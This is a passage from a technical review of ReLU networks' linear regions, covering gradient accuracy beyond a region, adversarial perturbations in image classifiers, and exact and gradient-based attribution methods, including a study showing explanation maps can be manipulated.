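| MNIST, one hidden layer | 1.73 → 2.40 | 9.7 → 5.9 | 66.3 → 8.8 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.85 → 2.57 | 3.1 → 5.8 | 100 → 11.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, one hidden layer | 9.70 → 13.28 | 42.8 → 25.0 | 91.8 → 28.0 |
| Traffic signs, one hidden layer | 12.24 → 14.55 | 37.5 → 33.2 | 44.7 → 34.7 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 23.31 → 40.92 | 47.2 → 50.6 | 100 → 57.1 |

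The penalty made much stronger guarantees possible, but it always lowered ordinary accuracy, severely so on CIFAR-10. The attacks also caused more errors in two of the penalised networks than in the ordinary ones, so for these networks the penalty mainly made robustness easier to prove.

A further experiment supports this interpretation. Croce and colleagues trained some networks with only the part of the penalty that concerns decision boundaries, leaving out the region term. For a network with ten hidden layers trained on MNIST, including the region term more than doubled the average distance within which they could prove that the prediction doesn't change, raising it from 0.20 to 0.48. It didn't make the network harder to attack, since the distance at which an attack succeeded fell from 1.62 to 1.48.

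Large regions make proofs easier because a verifier has to consider both states of every neuron that might switch within the permitted change, and few neurons can switch when the boundaries are far away. For a convolutional network with ordinary training, an exact verifier took almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 MNIST images and settled about 1% of them. For networks trained with the penalty, it took 35 to 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3%.

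In the fully connected traffic-sign network with one hidden layer, the penalty raised the proportion of test images whose nearest decision boundary was within the region radius from 1.12% to 99.97%. For almost every image, the gradients at that image alone were then enough to find the smallest change that alters the prediction. The test error fell slightly, from 12.27% to 11.15%. On MNIST, the proportion of images with a boundary within the region radius rose only from 0.02% to 0.20%.

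### Region size, training and accuracy

Ordinary training also changes the regions, although by much less. Hanin and Rolnick found that the distance to the nearest boundary rises quickly at first and then falls more slowly, while the number of regions along a line falls quickly and then rises more slowly. They speculate that the network first learns broad patterns, which need few regions, and later fits individual examples, which need many small ones. Their experiments did not test this explanation.

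A network needs enough regions to approximate a complicated function, but more regions don't necessarily make it more accurate. Montúfar and colleagues describe the number of regions as a measure of flexibility, and they give an example in which a network with two layers of ten neurons matches a curved boundary between two classes better than one with a single layer of 20. But Hanin and Rolnick's trained MNIST networks reached 95–98% accuracy with about as many regions along a line as they had at random initialisation. Lee and colleagues also found that two networks had the same accuracy even though the median radius of one was 15 times that of the other.

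The radius has a limitation of its own: it tells us where the gradient first changes, but not by how much.

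## How well does the gradient predict the network beyond its region?

People who use gradients rarely stay inside one region. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the input by $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$. This is more than 4,000 times the median region radius of 0.0006 that Lee and colleagues measured on MNIST. A step in a random direction can usually go further than the radius before it crosses a boundary, but even 28 times the radius is only 0.017. The first-order expansion is exact only within a region, so its exactness can't explain why gradients are often useful for larger changes.

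The usual explanation is that neighbouring regions have similar slopes. The network would then be nearly affine over many regions at once, and the gradient's prediction could stay fairly accurate across thousands of boundaries.

### Many boundaries, little change

The gradient can predict the output well even across several region boundaries. On any bounded interval, a ReLU network can compute the function that joins the points of the curve $y = x^2$ at multiples of 0.01 with straight lines. The slope of this function increases by 0.02 at each boundary. At $x = 1.005$ the slope is 2.01, so the gradient predicts that a step of 0.1 will raise the output by 0.201. The true increase is 0.211, so the prediction is only about 5% too low, although the step crosses ten boundaries.

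If we place the points ten times closer together, a step of 0.1 crosses 100 boundaries, but each crease is a tenth as sharp and the error is still 0.01. In the example network, the step from (2, 1) to (1, 2) crosses only one boundary, but the prediction is wrong by 3. The number of boundaries crossed is therefore a poor guide to the error.

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, found a similar mismatch in trained networks. They compared the number of regions along paths through the training data with absolute deviation, their name for the distance between the network's output and a straight line joining its values at the two ends of the path, integrated along the path. On the path from (2, 1) to (1, 2), the example network's output is 7 at the midpoint, where the straight line is at 8.5. The gap forms a triangle of height 1.5 and base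 $\sqrt{2}$, so the absolute deviation is about 1.06.

One experiment used ResNet18 networks of increasing width, trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% noisy labels. The number of regions kept growing with width. Absolute deviation rose at first, as the networks overfitted the noise, then fell in the widest networks, along with the test error. The widest networks therefore had the most regions but were closer to affine than some narrower ones. Absolute deviation was also lower with data augmentation and higher when more labels were wrong.

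This supports the idea that many neighbouring regions have nearly the same affine function. It doesn't directly test the gradient, because the straight line depends on the outputs at both ends of the path. The gradient at one end could still give a different slope along the path.

### What a nearly constant gradient guarantees

Suppose that along a step $d$, the gradient never differs from its starting value by more than a fraction $\alpha$ of its starting length. The slope along the step is then never wrong by more than $\alpha \|\nabla f(x)\| \|d\|$, and so

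$$\big|f(x+d) - f(x) - \nabla f(x) \cdot d\big| \le \alpha\, \|\nabla f(x)\|\, \|d\|.$$

For a step along the gradient, the predicted change is $\|\nabla f(x)\| \|d\|$, so the error is at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the prediction. The guarantee is much weaker in a random direction. With 3,072 inputs, as in a CIFAR image, the predicted change is typically about 1/55 as large, so $\alpha = 0.1$ allows an error more than five times the size of the prediction. The actual error may be far smaller, since a random direction is also nearly perpendicular to most changes in the gradient, but a small $\alpha$ doesn't guarantee this.

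### Why random networks are nearly linear

A rough calculation for a random network shows why $\alpha$ might be small. Take one hidden layer of $m$ neurons without biases,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x),$$

where each $u_i$ is $+1/\sqrt{m}$ or $-1/\sqrt{m}$ at random and the entries of $w_i$ are random with variance $1/d$. Let the input have length $\sqrt{d}$, and move it a distance $R$ in a random direction. A neuron switches if its hyperplane passes between the old and new inputs. The probability of this is the angle between them divided by $\pi$, or about $R/(\pi\sqrt{d})$.

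Each switch adds or removes one vector $u_i w_i$ from the gradient. Because their signs are random, these vectors partly cancel, and the squared length of their sum grows only in proportion to their number. The starting gradient is a similar sum over the half of the neurons that are on. Comparing the two gives

$$\alpha \approx \sqrt{\frac{2R}{\pi\sqrt{d}}}.$$

For a step of length 1, the gradient changes by about 15% with 784 inputs and about 4% with the 150,528 inputs of an ImageNet photograph. The width $m$ doesn't appear in the formula, so with 784 inputs and a million neurons the gradient would still change by about 15%, even though the step would cross about 11,000 boundaries.

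The gradient of this network has a length of about 0.7, which is the typical size of the output. A step of length 1 along the gradient can therefore reverse the output's sign, even though the input has length 28. This is a simple case of an adversarial perturbation, a small change to the input chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, call the typical distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example the "mesoscopic" scale. It is much larger than a region but small enough that the network may still be almost linear. They credit Bubeck and colleagues with proving in 2021 that random networks are almost linear at this scale. Their definition of "almost linear" requires $\alpha$ to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows, for every step much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$. This is harder to prove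 than the estimate above, which is for a step in a random direction.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, use near-linearity in a proof for convolutional networks. Their networks have random weights and a single output whose sign gives the class. With high probability, three things are true for constants $a$ and $C$:

- The output is between $-a$ and $a$.
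- The gradient at the input has a length of at least $C$.
- Within a distance $2a/C$ of the input, the gradient changes by at most $C/3$.

The gradient's length is then at least $2C/3$ everywhere within that distance. If we keep moving in the direction that pushes the output towards the other sign, the output changes by at least $(2a/C)(2C/3) = 4a/3$, which is more than $a$, so the predicted class changes. Daniely and Mehalel also prove that a single step along the starting gradient is enough with probability at least 95%. The length of this step doesn't grow with the size of the image.

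A gradient that changes by a third is too unstable for accurate predictions. But the bound tightens as the image gets larger, because the gradient of a random network spreads over many positions and no single position has much influence.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers whose width doesn't grow too much from one layer to the next. It also requires an activation function with a bounded second derivative, which rules out ReLU. Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that similar ideas would work for ReLU. Earlier proofs showed that random fully connected ReLU networks have adversarial examples at about the same distance. Early results required each layer to be narrower than the one before, but later ones had no condition on the widths.

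Training makes the weights depend on the data, so these proofs no longer apply. Melamed and colleagues could still handle a special case, in which they train only the hidden layer of a one-hidden-layer network and all the training data lie in a flat subspace of the input space. Gradient descent then changes each neuron's weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs, so the weights keep their random starting values in directions perpendicular to the data. In those directions, the trained network still behaves like a random one.

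For a step of length $R$ in such a direction, with $k$ perpendicular dimensions and $m$ neurons, they prove that the perpendicular part of the gradient changes by at most

$$20LR\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(m/\delta)}{k}} + \frac{\log(1/\delta)}{m}\right)$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $L$ limits how quickly the activation function's slope can change. With 700 perpendicular dimensions, 1,000 neurons, $L = R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 2.4. The proof guarantees a gradient no longer than the activation function's smallest slope, which is below 1 for the smoothed leaky ReLU they give as an example. The theorem therefore tells us nothing about a network of that size. With 150,000 perpendicular dimensions and as many neurons, the bound falls to 0.2 and becomes more useful. This theorem doesn't cover ReLU either, since it needs a smooth activation function whose slope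 is always positive.

### How much the gradient changes in trained classifiers

Melamed and colleagues also measured $\alpha$ directly in two trained image classifiers, WRN-28-10 for CIFAR-100 and Swin-L for ImageNet. From each test image, they took a step in one of two directions:

- For the random direction, they raised or lowered every input value by the same amount $\varepsilon$, choosing each sign at random.
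- For the adversarial direction, they followed the gradient, scaled so that its largest entry was $\varepsilon$.

The value of $\varepsilon$ was 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They clipped any values that left the valid range. They divided each step into 100 equal parts and computed the gradient after each part. They then measured how much the gradient had changed since the start and since the previous part, both relative to its starting length.

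In random directions, both changes were very small and varied little between images. In adversarial directions, the change from one part to the next was still very small, but these changes added up to a larger total, which also varied much more between images. Melamed and colleagues give these results as curves rather than numbers. The caption of their plot swaps the two directions relative to the text, which this description follows.

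The adversarial step changes most input values by less than $\varepsilon$, so it is shorter than the random step, which changes every value by $\varepsilon$. The gradient still changes more along the adversarial step, so the difference between the directions is larger than it first appears.

The average total change was nearly the same for both datasets, although an ImageNet photograph has almost 50 times as many input values as an image from the other dataset. Melamed and colleagues take this as support for near-linearity, because $\alpha$ shouldn't grow with the number of inputs. But the definition of near-linearity requires $\alpha$ to shrink towards zero, and it didn't. The two classifiers also differ in architecture, data and step size, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

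In a second experiment, they compared the logits with their first-order expansion along the path from an image to an adversarial example. The two were similar in the cases they show. They also show an image on which a standard attack had failed, where the logits looked less linear, and suggest that such images cause the high variance in adversarial directions.

Both classifiers came from a benchmark of models built to resist adversarial perturbations, so the results may not apply to ordinary classifiers. Swin-L is also a transformer with a smooth activation function, so it has no affine regions. The experiment shows that a gradient can remain similar over a useful distance, but not that this happens because thousands of ReLU regions have similar slopes.

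### A test in which the linear prediction always failed

*Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (Armenta, 2026) reports a much less favourable result. Armenta used the affine function at an image to compute a change that should make the network prefer a different class, then checked whether it did. The test covered ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet, all pretrained on ImageNet. Three source images, three source classes and two target classes gave 18 cases per network, 54 in total.

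In each case, he looked for the change with the smallest sum of absolute values that should raise the target class's logit 0.1 above the source class's, while keeping every pixel within its valid range. The solution is to push the input value with the largest effect on the difference between the two logits as far as it can go, then do the same with the next most influential value, and stop when the affine function predicts a lead of 0.1.

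All 54 changes left the region, meaning that at least one ReLU switched or at least one max-pooling unit selected a different input. The target logit never overtook the source logit, but the predicted class could still have changed if a third class overtook both.

Armenta gives full details for only one case, an attempt to change the classification from golden retriever to tiger cat. The affine function predicted that the cat's logit would be 0.1 higher than the retriever's. The actual logits were 14.77 for the retriever and 2.27 for the cat, so the predicted difference was off by 12.6. The surviving record doesn't show which of the three networks this was. The individual records of the other cases are lost, so nobody can check the count of 54 or tell how far off the other predictions were.

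Leaving the region does not by itself explain the failure, because a gradient's prediction can stay accurate across many boundaries, as it did for the piecewise-linear version of $x^2$. Regions are so small that almost any visible change to an image switches at least one of a large network's ReLUs. The error in the logits is stronger evidence against near-linearity.

### Direction, size and training

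The two sets of results are compatible because they come from tests of different changes in different networks. The table compares the ImageNet experiments, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column describes the golden retriever case, whose values we can convert to this scale by dividing by about 4.4.

| | Random step | Adversarial step | Armenta's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | To resist perturbations | To resist perturbations | Ordinary |
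| Largest change to one value | 0.016 | 0.016 | About 0.9 |
| Length of the step | Up to 6.1 | Shorter | About 4.2 |
| Result | Gradient changes very little | Gradient changes more | Prediction wrong by 12.6 |

Armenta describes his changes as far outside any standard limit. This is true of the largest change to a single value, which was close to the difference between black and white. But the step as a whole was shorter than the random step in the other experiment. The main difference in size is that the random step alters every value slightly, while Armenta's method is designed to alter a few values as much as possible.

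Choosing those values probably makes the prediction worse. Armenta's method selects the inputs with the most extreme effects out of 150,528. Some of these effects will be extreme only in the current region and will probably become less extreme once the input moves. The method still relies on them while changing the selected inputs as far as the pixel range allows. A random step doesn't favour inputs whose effects the gradient exaggerates, so its errors have more chance to cancel. Neither paper tested this explanation.

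Evidence on decision boundaries suggests that both direction and training matter. Let $F$ be the difference between two classes' logits, so the decision boundary is where $F = 0$. For a smooth network, the boundary's curvature in a direction $v$ of length 1 along it is

$$\frac{v^\top H v}{\|\nabla F\|},$$

up to a sign, where $H$ is the Hessian of $F$. This is the rate at which the gradient's component along $v$ changes, relative to the gradient's length, so it is closely related to $\alpha$. A flat boundary is what we would expect of a nearly affine function.

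Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured this curvature for CIFAR-10 classifiers, using 50 test images. The boundary curved more in directions where it was especially close to the image than in random directions. Networks trained on adversarially perturbed images (adversarial training) had flatter boundaries, though the difference was smaller in random directions. The training method affected the curvature much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did.

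This pattern fits the experiments above. Melamed and colleagues tested networks trained for robustness, whose gradients we would expect to be more stable, and still found more change in adversarial directions. Armenta tested ordinary networks with changes chosen to have a large effect. However, Paiton and colleagues leave non-smooth activation functions such as ReLU for future work. None of these studies varied direction, size and training separately on the same ReLU network, so we can't say how much each contributed to Armenta's result.

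### What "curvature" means for a ReLU network

Some papers report curvature for ReLU networks, although the Hessian of such a network is zero almost everywhere. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, acknowledge that the curvature of a ReLU network's decision boundary is, strictly speaking, either zero or undefined everywhere. They estimate curvature by finite differences, subtracting the gradients at two nearby inputs and dividing by the distance between the inputs.

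For a step of length $h$ in a direction $v$ of length 1, the simplest version is

$$\frac{\nabla f(x + hv) - \nabla f(x)}{h}.$$

In a ReLU network, the numerator is the sum of all the jumps in the gradient between the two inputs. If the step stays inside a region, the estimate is exactly zero. If it crosses one boundary, the estimate is that boundary's jump divided by $h$, so it is largest just after the crossing and then falls as $h$ grows. Changing $h$ can therefore make the estimate larger or smaller, even with the same network and starting point.

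The table shows the estimated second derivative along the step for two functions. The first is the example network, starting at (2, 1) and moving straight down. The second is the piecewise-linear version of $x^2$, starting at 1.005.

| Function | Step $h$ | Boundaries crossed | Change in slope | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example network | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Example network | 1.25 | 1 | −2 | −1.6 |
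| Example network | 2.5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Example network | 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Piecewise-linear $x^2$ | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Piecewise-linear $x^2$ | 0.006 | 1 | 0.02 | 3.3 |
| Piecewise-linear $x^2$ | 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Piecewise-linear $x^2$ | 1 | 100 | 2 | 2 |

For the example network, even the sign of the finite-difference estimate depends on the step size. For the second function, the estimate settles at 2, the second derivative of $x^2$, once the step spans many regions. A finite difference can therefore measure a real trend if the creases are small, numerous and regular. Shortening the step improves the estimate for a smooth function until rounding errors dominate, but for a ReLU network, a step that is too short gives zero, however strongly the function bends at a larger scale.

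Jetley and colleagues say that their method implicitly smooths the network. We can make this precise. The finite difference above is the exact rate at which the gradient of another function changes along $v$:

$$\bar{f}(x) = \frac{1}{h}\int_0^h f(x + sv)\, ds.$$

This function averages the network's output over the segment from $x$ to $x + hv$, so $h$ sets the amount of smoothing. A reported curvature for a ReLU network is hard to interpret without its step size, and two papers that use different step sizes may be measuring different things.

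Jetley and colleagues used this method on images they had moved to a nearby decision boundary. They averaged the estimated Hessians there and extracted the most strongly curved directions. In a CIFAR-10 classifier, one such direction was a pattern of diagonal stripes. Both adding the pattern to an image and subtracting it made the network more likely to predict "frog". The class score often responded almost symmetrically like this, which the gradient cannot predict because its linear estimate gives opposite changes for adding and subtracting the same pattern.

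A first-order expansion can't represent a response in which opposite steps change the output in the same direction, because it always predicts opposite effects for opposite steps. At the centre of a perfectly symmetric response, the best linear prediction is no change, even though a large enough step in either direction changes the predicted class.

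## What can a gradient explain about a prediction?

People who ask for an explanation of a prediction may want to know how the output would change if an input changed, which we call sensitivity, or how much each input contributed to the output. At (2, 1) in the example network, the gradient is (9, 3), so raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the output by 0.9. The gradient gives the sensitivity exactly for any change that stays inside the region. It doesn't tell us how much of the output of 10 comes from $x_1$ and how much from $x_2$.

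### Contributions depend on the comparison

In the full-gradient calculation, multiplying each input by its slope at (2, 1) gave 18 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$, leaving an offset of −11. This offset is the difficulty behind Srinivas and Fleuret's impossibility result.

Many methods avoid the offset by comparing the input with a baseline, such as a black image, and dividing up the difference between the two outputs. Suppose the baseline is (0, 2), where the example network's output is 1, so the rise to explain is 9. If we first change $x_1$ from 0 to 2, the output rises to 13, and changing $x_2$ from 2 to 1 then lowers it to 10. If we change $x_2$ first, the output stays at 1, and $x_1$ accounts for the whole rise. Integrated gradients changes $x_1$ and $x_2$ together along a straight line and adds up the effect of each along the way.

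| Method at (2, 1) | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 18 | 3 | −11 |
| Baseline (0, 2), $x_1$ first | 12 | −3 | 1 |
| Baseline (0, 2), $x_2$ first | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Baseline (0, 2), straight line | 14 | −5 | 1 |
| Baseline (0, 0), straight line | 7.71 | 1.29 | 1 |

Every row is correct and adds up to 10. The two baselines have the same output, but the contribution of $x_2$ is negative with one and positive with the other. Averaging over both orders gives 10.5 and −1.5, the Shapley values that the explanation method SHAP is based on. To report a contribution, we therefore have to choose a baseline and a path, which the gradient doesn't determine.

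### Integrated gradients as an average over regions

For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, integrated gradients gives input $i$ the contribution

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\,dt.$$

In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant in each region, so the integral is an average of the gradients of the regions on the path, each weighted by the fraction of the path that lies in that region.

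The first two thirds of the path from (0, 2) to (2, 1) lie in region 0110, where the gradient is (6, 6), and the last third lies in region 1110, where it is (9, 3). The average gradient along the path is (7, 5). If the path ends at (3, 1) instead, half of it lies in each region, and the average is (7.5, 4.5).

| Endpoint | (2, 1) | (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 10 | 19 |
| Gradient at the endpoint | (9, 3) | (9, 3) |
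| Average gradient from (0, 2) | (7, 5) | (7.5, 4.5) |
| Contribution of $x_1$ | 14 | 22.5 |
| Contribution of $x_2$ | −5 | −4.5 |
| Rise from the baseline | 9 | 18 |

The gradient (9, 3) describes how the output responds to a small change at either endpoint. The averages (7, 5) and (7.5, 4.5) describe the network's average response between the baseline and each endpoint, so we can't use them to predict the effect of a further change. At (2, 1), if we used the average, we would predict that raising $x_1$ by 0.1 adds 0.7 to the output, but it adds 0.9.

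We can't get sensitivities by subtracting contributions either. Moving from (2, 1) to (3, 1) changes only $x_1$ and raises the output by 9. The contribution of $x_1$ rises by 8.5 and that of $x_2$ by 0.5, although $x_2$ has the same value at both points. This happens because more of the new path lies in region 1110, where $x_2$ has a smaller slope.

Software usually approximates the integral from the gradient at evenly spaced points. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced ExactLine, which finds every region on the path and so computes the integral exactly. It follows the line through the network one layer at a time. Along a straight segment, each pre-activation in the next layer changes at a constant rate, so its values at the two ends determine where it reaches zero. On the path from (0, 2) to (2, 1), $z_1$ goes from −2 to 1 and reaches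 zero two thirds of the way along. ExactLine cuts the segment at every such point and repeats the process on each piece in the next layer.

With $l$ layers of $n$ ReLUs, the number of pieces could grow as fast as $n^l$. But most neurons don't switch along a given line, and the method often took only seconds for networks with more than 60,000 neurons. It took over an hour on large ImageNet networks because of their very large max-pooling layers. The exact sum also requires the output to be a logit, since a softmax probability is not linear within each region.

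Sotoudeh and Thakur used the exact values to measure the error of the usual approximation. The standard recommendation for the approximation is to use enough points that the contributions add up to roughly the difference between the two outputs. The table shows the results for three CIFAR-10 networks with a black baseline. The last three columns give the average number of gradients, excluding a few images that needed more than 1,000 samples.

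| Network | Error with the recommended number of points | Gradients for the exact answer | Gradients for 5% error, usual sum | Gradients for 5% error, trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25% | 2,583 | 137 | 92 |
| Medium | 24% | 3,579 | 150 | 92 |
| Large | 45% | 14,065 | 269 | 223 |

The recommended check fails because errors in different pixels can cancel in the total. The usual sum takes the gradient at the start of each interval, while the trapezoidal rule averages the gradients at both ends. The trapezoidal rule was better on average but not for every image. A few hundred gradients were usually enough on paths that crossed thousands of regions, which suggests that many neighbouring regions had similar gradients or that their differences averaged out.

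### Explanations that include their own limits

A gradient alone doesn't show how far we can trust it. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, proposed a method called OpenBox that also reports the region in which the gradient holds. For each input, it records the activation pattern, multiplies out the layers to get the slope and offset, and lists the inequalities that bound the region. For (2, 1), the explanation would be

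$$f = 9x_1 + 3x_2 - 11 \quad \text{while} \quad x_1 > x_2,\;\; 3x_1 + x_2 > 4,\;\; x_2 > 0.$$

The formula therefore holds for any $x_2$ strictly between 0 and 2, as long as $x_1$ stays at 2. The inequalities also explain why the network uses this formula rather than another. Chu and colleagues count two inequalities per hidden neuron, because their method also covers activation functions with more than two pieces. A ReLU needs only one per neuron, and many of these are redundant.

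Most of the computation in an explanation goes into the inequalities. Suppose a digit classifier has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and ten outputs. Finding an image's activation pattern takes about 1.8 million multiplications, and by the formula in the paper, collapsing the layers takes about 793 million. The slopes and offsets of the ten logits alone would need only one backward pass per logit. The remaining work goes into the gradients of the hidden neurons, which the inequalities require.

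The result can also be too long to read. This network has 2,000 hidden neurons, so before we remove redundant inequalities, the description of one region contains 1.57 million numbers, compared with 1.8 million parameters in the whole network.

OpenBox computes explanations only for regions that contain training data, and adds another whenever a new input falls elsewhere. Chu and colleagues tested it on very small networks. One had two inputs and 22 hidden neurons, and OpenBox found 266 regions, far fewer than the $2^{22}$ (roughly 4 million) conceivable activation patterns. Two others classified pairs of clothing types from 784 pixels with ten hidden neurons, and had 78 and 23 regions containing the data.

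LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. On 600 test images from each clothing dataset, OpenBox reproduced the network's predictions exactly, while LIME's model was far off on the harder task of telling coats from pullovers. For about half of the images, OpenBox also gave the image and its nearest neighbour slopes in exactly the same direction. LIME's explanations for such pairs were less similar throughout.

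For the other half, even ten hidden neurons were enough to give neighbouring images different slopes. In the larger MNIST network that Lee and colleagues examined, all 10,000 test images had different Jacobians. Exact explanations of such a network don't group similar images, because each image has a different explanation.

Exact slopes can also be hard to interpret. Chu and colleagues describe the ordinary network's slopes for coats and pullovers as cluttered. They trained a second network with constraints that favour non-negative weights and few connections. Its slopes clearly highlighted the collar of a coat and the shoulders of a pullover, while test accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 86.7%. The explanation method was the same for both networks, so the improvement came from changing the network.

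### Listing every region in a chosen area

In *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, Dethise and Canini list every linear region within an area the user selects. They represent each ReLU by a variable that is 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off, and write the network as a set of linear constraints. A standard solver then finds one possible activation pattern. They add a constraint that excludes this pattern and run the solver again, repeating until no patterns are left.

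They applied this to Pensieve, a network with 25 inputs and two hidden layers that chooses the quality of streamed video. They fixed 23 inputs at their averages and varied the other two, the amount of buffered video and the connection speed. As conditions improved, the choice went from 750 to 1,850 kilobits per second, skipping 1,200, which was also available. The gradient at one input would not have shown this, and testing sampled inputs could not have ruled out a small area where the network chose 1,200. The finding applies only to that two-dimensional slice.

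They solved their examples in between a few seconds and a few minutes, but give no upper limit on the solving time and say the method isn't applicable to computer vision or language models.

Dethise and Canini also rescale the slopes, because a slope depends on the units of its input. They multiply each slope by the range of its input, or by the input's standard deviation if it has no fixed range. If $x_1$ ranged from 0 to 1 and $x_2$ from 0 to 10, the slopes (9, 3) would become 9 and 30, and $x_2$ would count as the more important input. The rescaled numbers describe how the affine function would behave over the full ranges, and the network behaves the same way only if the region extends that far.

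More recent work returns to explaining one input at a time. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, argue that listing every region is impractical for all but very small networks. Their method, Re3, computes the slope and offset at a single input from its activation pattern, as in the matrix product derived earlier. It also reports which neurons are active and combines the results over many inputs into a ranking of features.

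Barua and colleagues state that a developer can adjust any feature and calculate the exact change in the output, but this is true only until a ReLU switches. The slope and offset don't show when that will happen. The inequalities that OpenBox reports would show which changes leave the region.

### Changing the explanation but not the output

Two nearly identical images can have the same prediction but very different gradients. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that they could slightly alter an image to produce an explanation of their choice.

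In each trial, they picked two ImageNet photographs at random. They computed an explanation map for one, then altered the other slightly until its map resembled the first. With $h$ as the explanation map, $h^t$ as the target map and $g$ as the network's output, they searched for an altered image $\tilde{x}$ that minimised

$$\|h(\tilde{x}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(\tilde{x}) - g(x)\|^2.$$

The first term moves the map towards the target, and the second keeps the output the same. The constant $\gamma$ sets the balance between them.

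Searching by gradient descent requires differentiating the map, which for a gradient map means taking second derivatives of the network. A ReLU's second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the search used SoftPlus in place of the ReLUs. The finished image was then tested on the original network.

"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" tests six explanation methods on a VGG-16 network, including the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients, with 100 trials for each. Each trial altered an image to make its explanation map match a chosen target map. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals, and their maps closely resembled the targets. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. The attack also worked on three other ImageNet networks, and on a CIFAR-10 network with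 the one method tried there. In one demonstration, the altered image's map contained a legible sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated.

### Why the gradient can turn while the output stays constant

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the result by looking at the surface on which the output is constant. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface, so if the gradient turns sharply as an input moves along the surface, the surface must be strongly curved.

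In a ReLU network, a surface of constant output consists of flat pieces that meet at region boundaries. In the example, the points with $f = 10$ near (2, 1) form the line $9x_1 + 3x_2 = 21$. At (1.75, 1.75), this line meets the boundary of $a_1$ and continues as $6x_1 + 6x_2 = 21$. The output is 10 at both (2, 1) and (1.5, 2), but the gradients there are (9, 3) and (6, 6). An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 input values, so an attacker can move it in 150,527 independent directions without changing the output to first order.

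For SoftPlus networks, they proved a limit on how far the gradient can turn. Let $n$ be the gradient divided by its length, and let $s$ be the distance between two inputs $p$ and $q$, measured along the surface. Then, provided the gradient doesn't become too short,

$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, s \le \beta C s,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface nearby and $C$ depends on the weights. ReLU corresponds to an infinite $\beta$, so the theorem gives no guarantee for the ReLU network itself.

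The curvature of a surface is, by definition, the rate at which its perpendicular turns. The argument therefore restates the instability in geometric terms and doesn't explain why trained networks have such strongly curved surfaces. It is still useful because it identifies smaller $\beta$ and smaller weights as ways to limit the problem.

### Smoothing the explanation

The simplest remedy in the 2019 paper replaces the ReLUs with SoftPlus, with $\beta$ at about 1, only while computing the explanation, and leaves the trained network unchanged. Applied to a manipulated image, this recovered a map similar to the original map. When Dombrowski and colleagues attacked the smoothed maps directly, the results resembled the target maps less than they had with ReLUs.

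SmoothGrad, an earlier method that averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image, gave similar protection. For a single ReLU neuron, the two methods are equivalent if the noise has the right distribution. SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50 gradients, while the SoftPlus version needs one.

The ordinary gradient is exact inside its region by construction, and both methods lose this exactness. The SoftPlus map is the gradient of a different network, whose outputs can differ from those of the network that made the prediction. A smoothed map may describe the original network's behaviour over a wider area, but this needs testing.

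### Training networks with more stable gradients

The alternative is to change the network so that its true gradient is more stable. In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 in three ways:

- Weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at every training step.
- SoftPlus replaces ReLU during training as well as in use.
- A Hessian penalty adds the sum of the squared entries of the input Hessian to the training loss.

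They then added random noise to the test images, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range, and computed the correlation between the gradient maps before and after. A correlation of 1 means the noise did not change the map's pattern.

| Activation | Weight decay | Hessian penalty | Accuracy (%) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 85.75 | 0.32 |
| ReLU | 0.0005 | 0 | 88.63 | 0.45 |
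| ReLU | 0.005 | 0 | 86.10 | 0.62 |
| ReLU | 0.01 | 0 | 81.41 | 0.64 |
| SoftPlus, $\beta = 10$ | 0 | 0 | 85.61 | 0.34 |
| SoftPlus, $\beta = 10$ | 0.0005 | 0 | 88.84 | 0.49 |
| SoftPlus, $\beta = 1$ | 0.0005 | 0 | 86.80 | 0.63 |
| SoftPlus, $\beta = 10$ | 0 | $10^{-6}$ | 85.74 | 0.73 |
| SoftPlus, $\beta = 10$ | 0 | $10^{-5}$ | 85.56 | 0.84 |
| SoftPlus, $\beta = 10$ | 0 | $10^{-3}$ | 82.40 | 0.94 |

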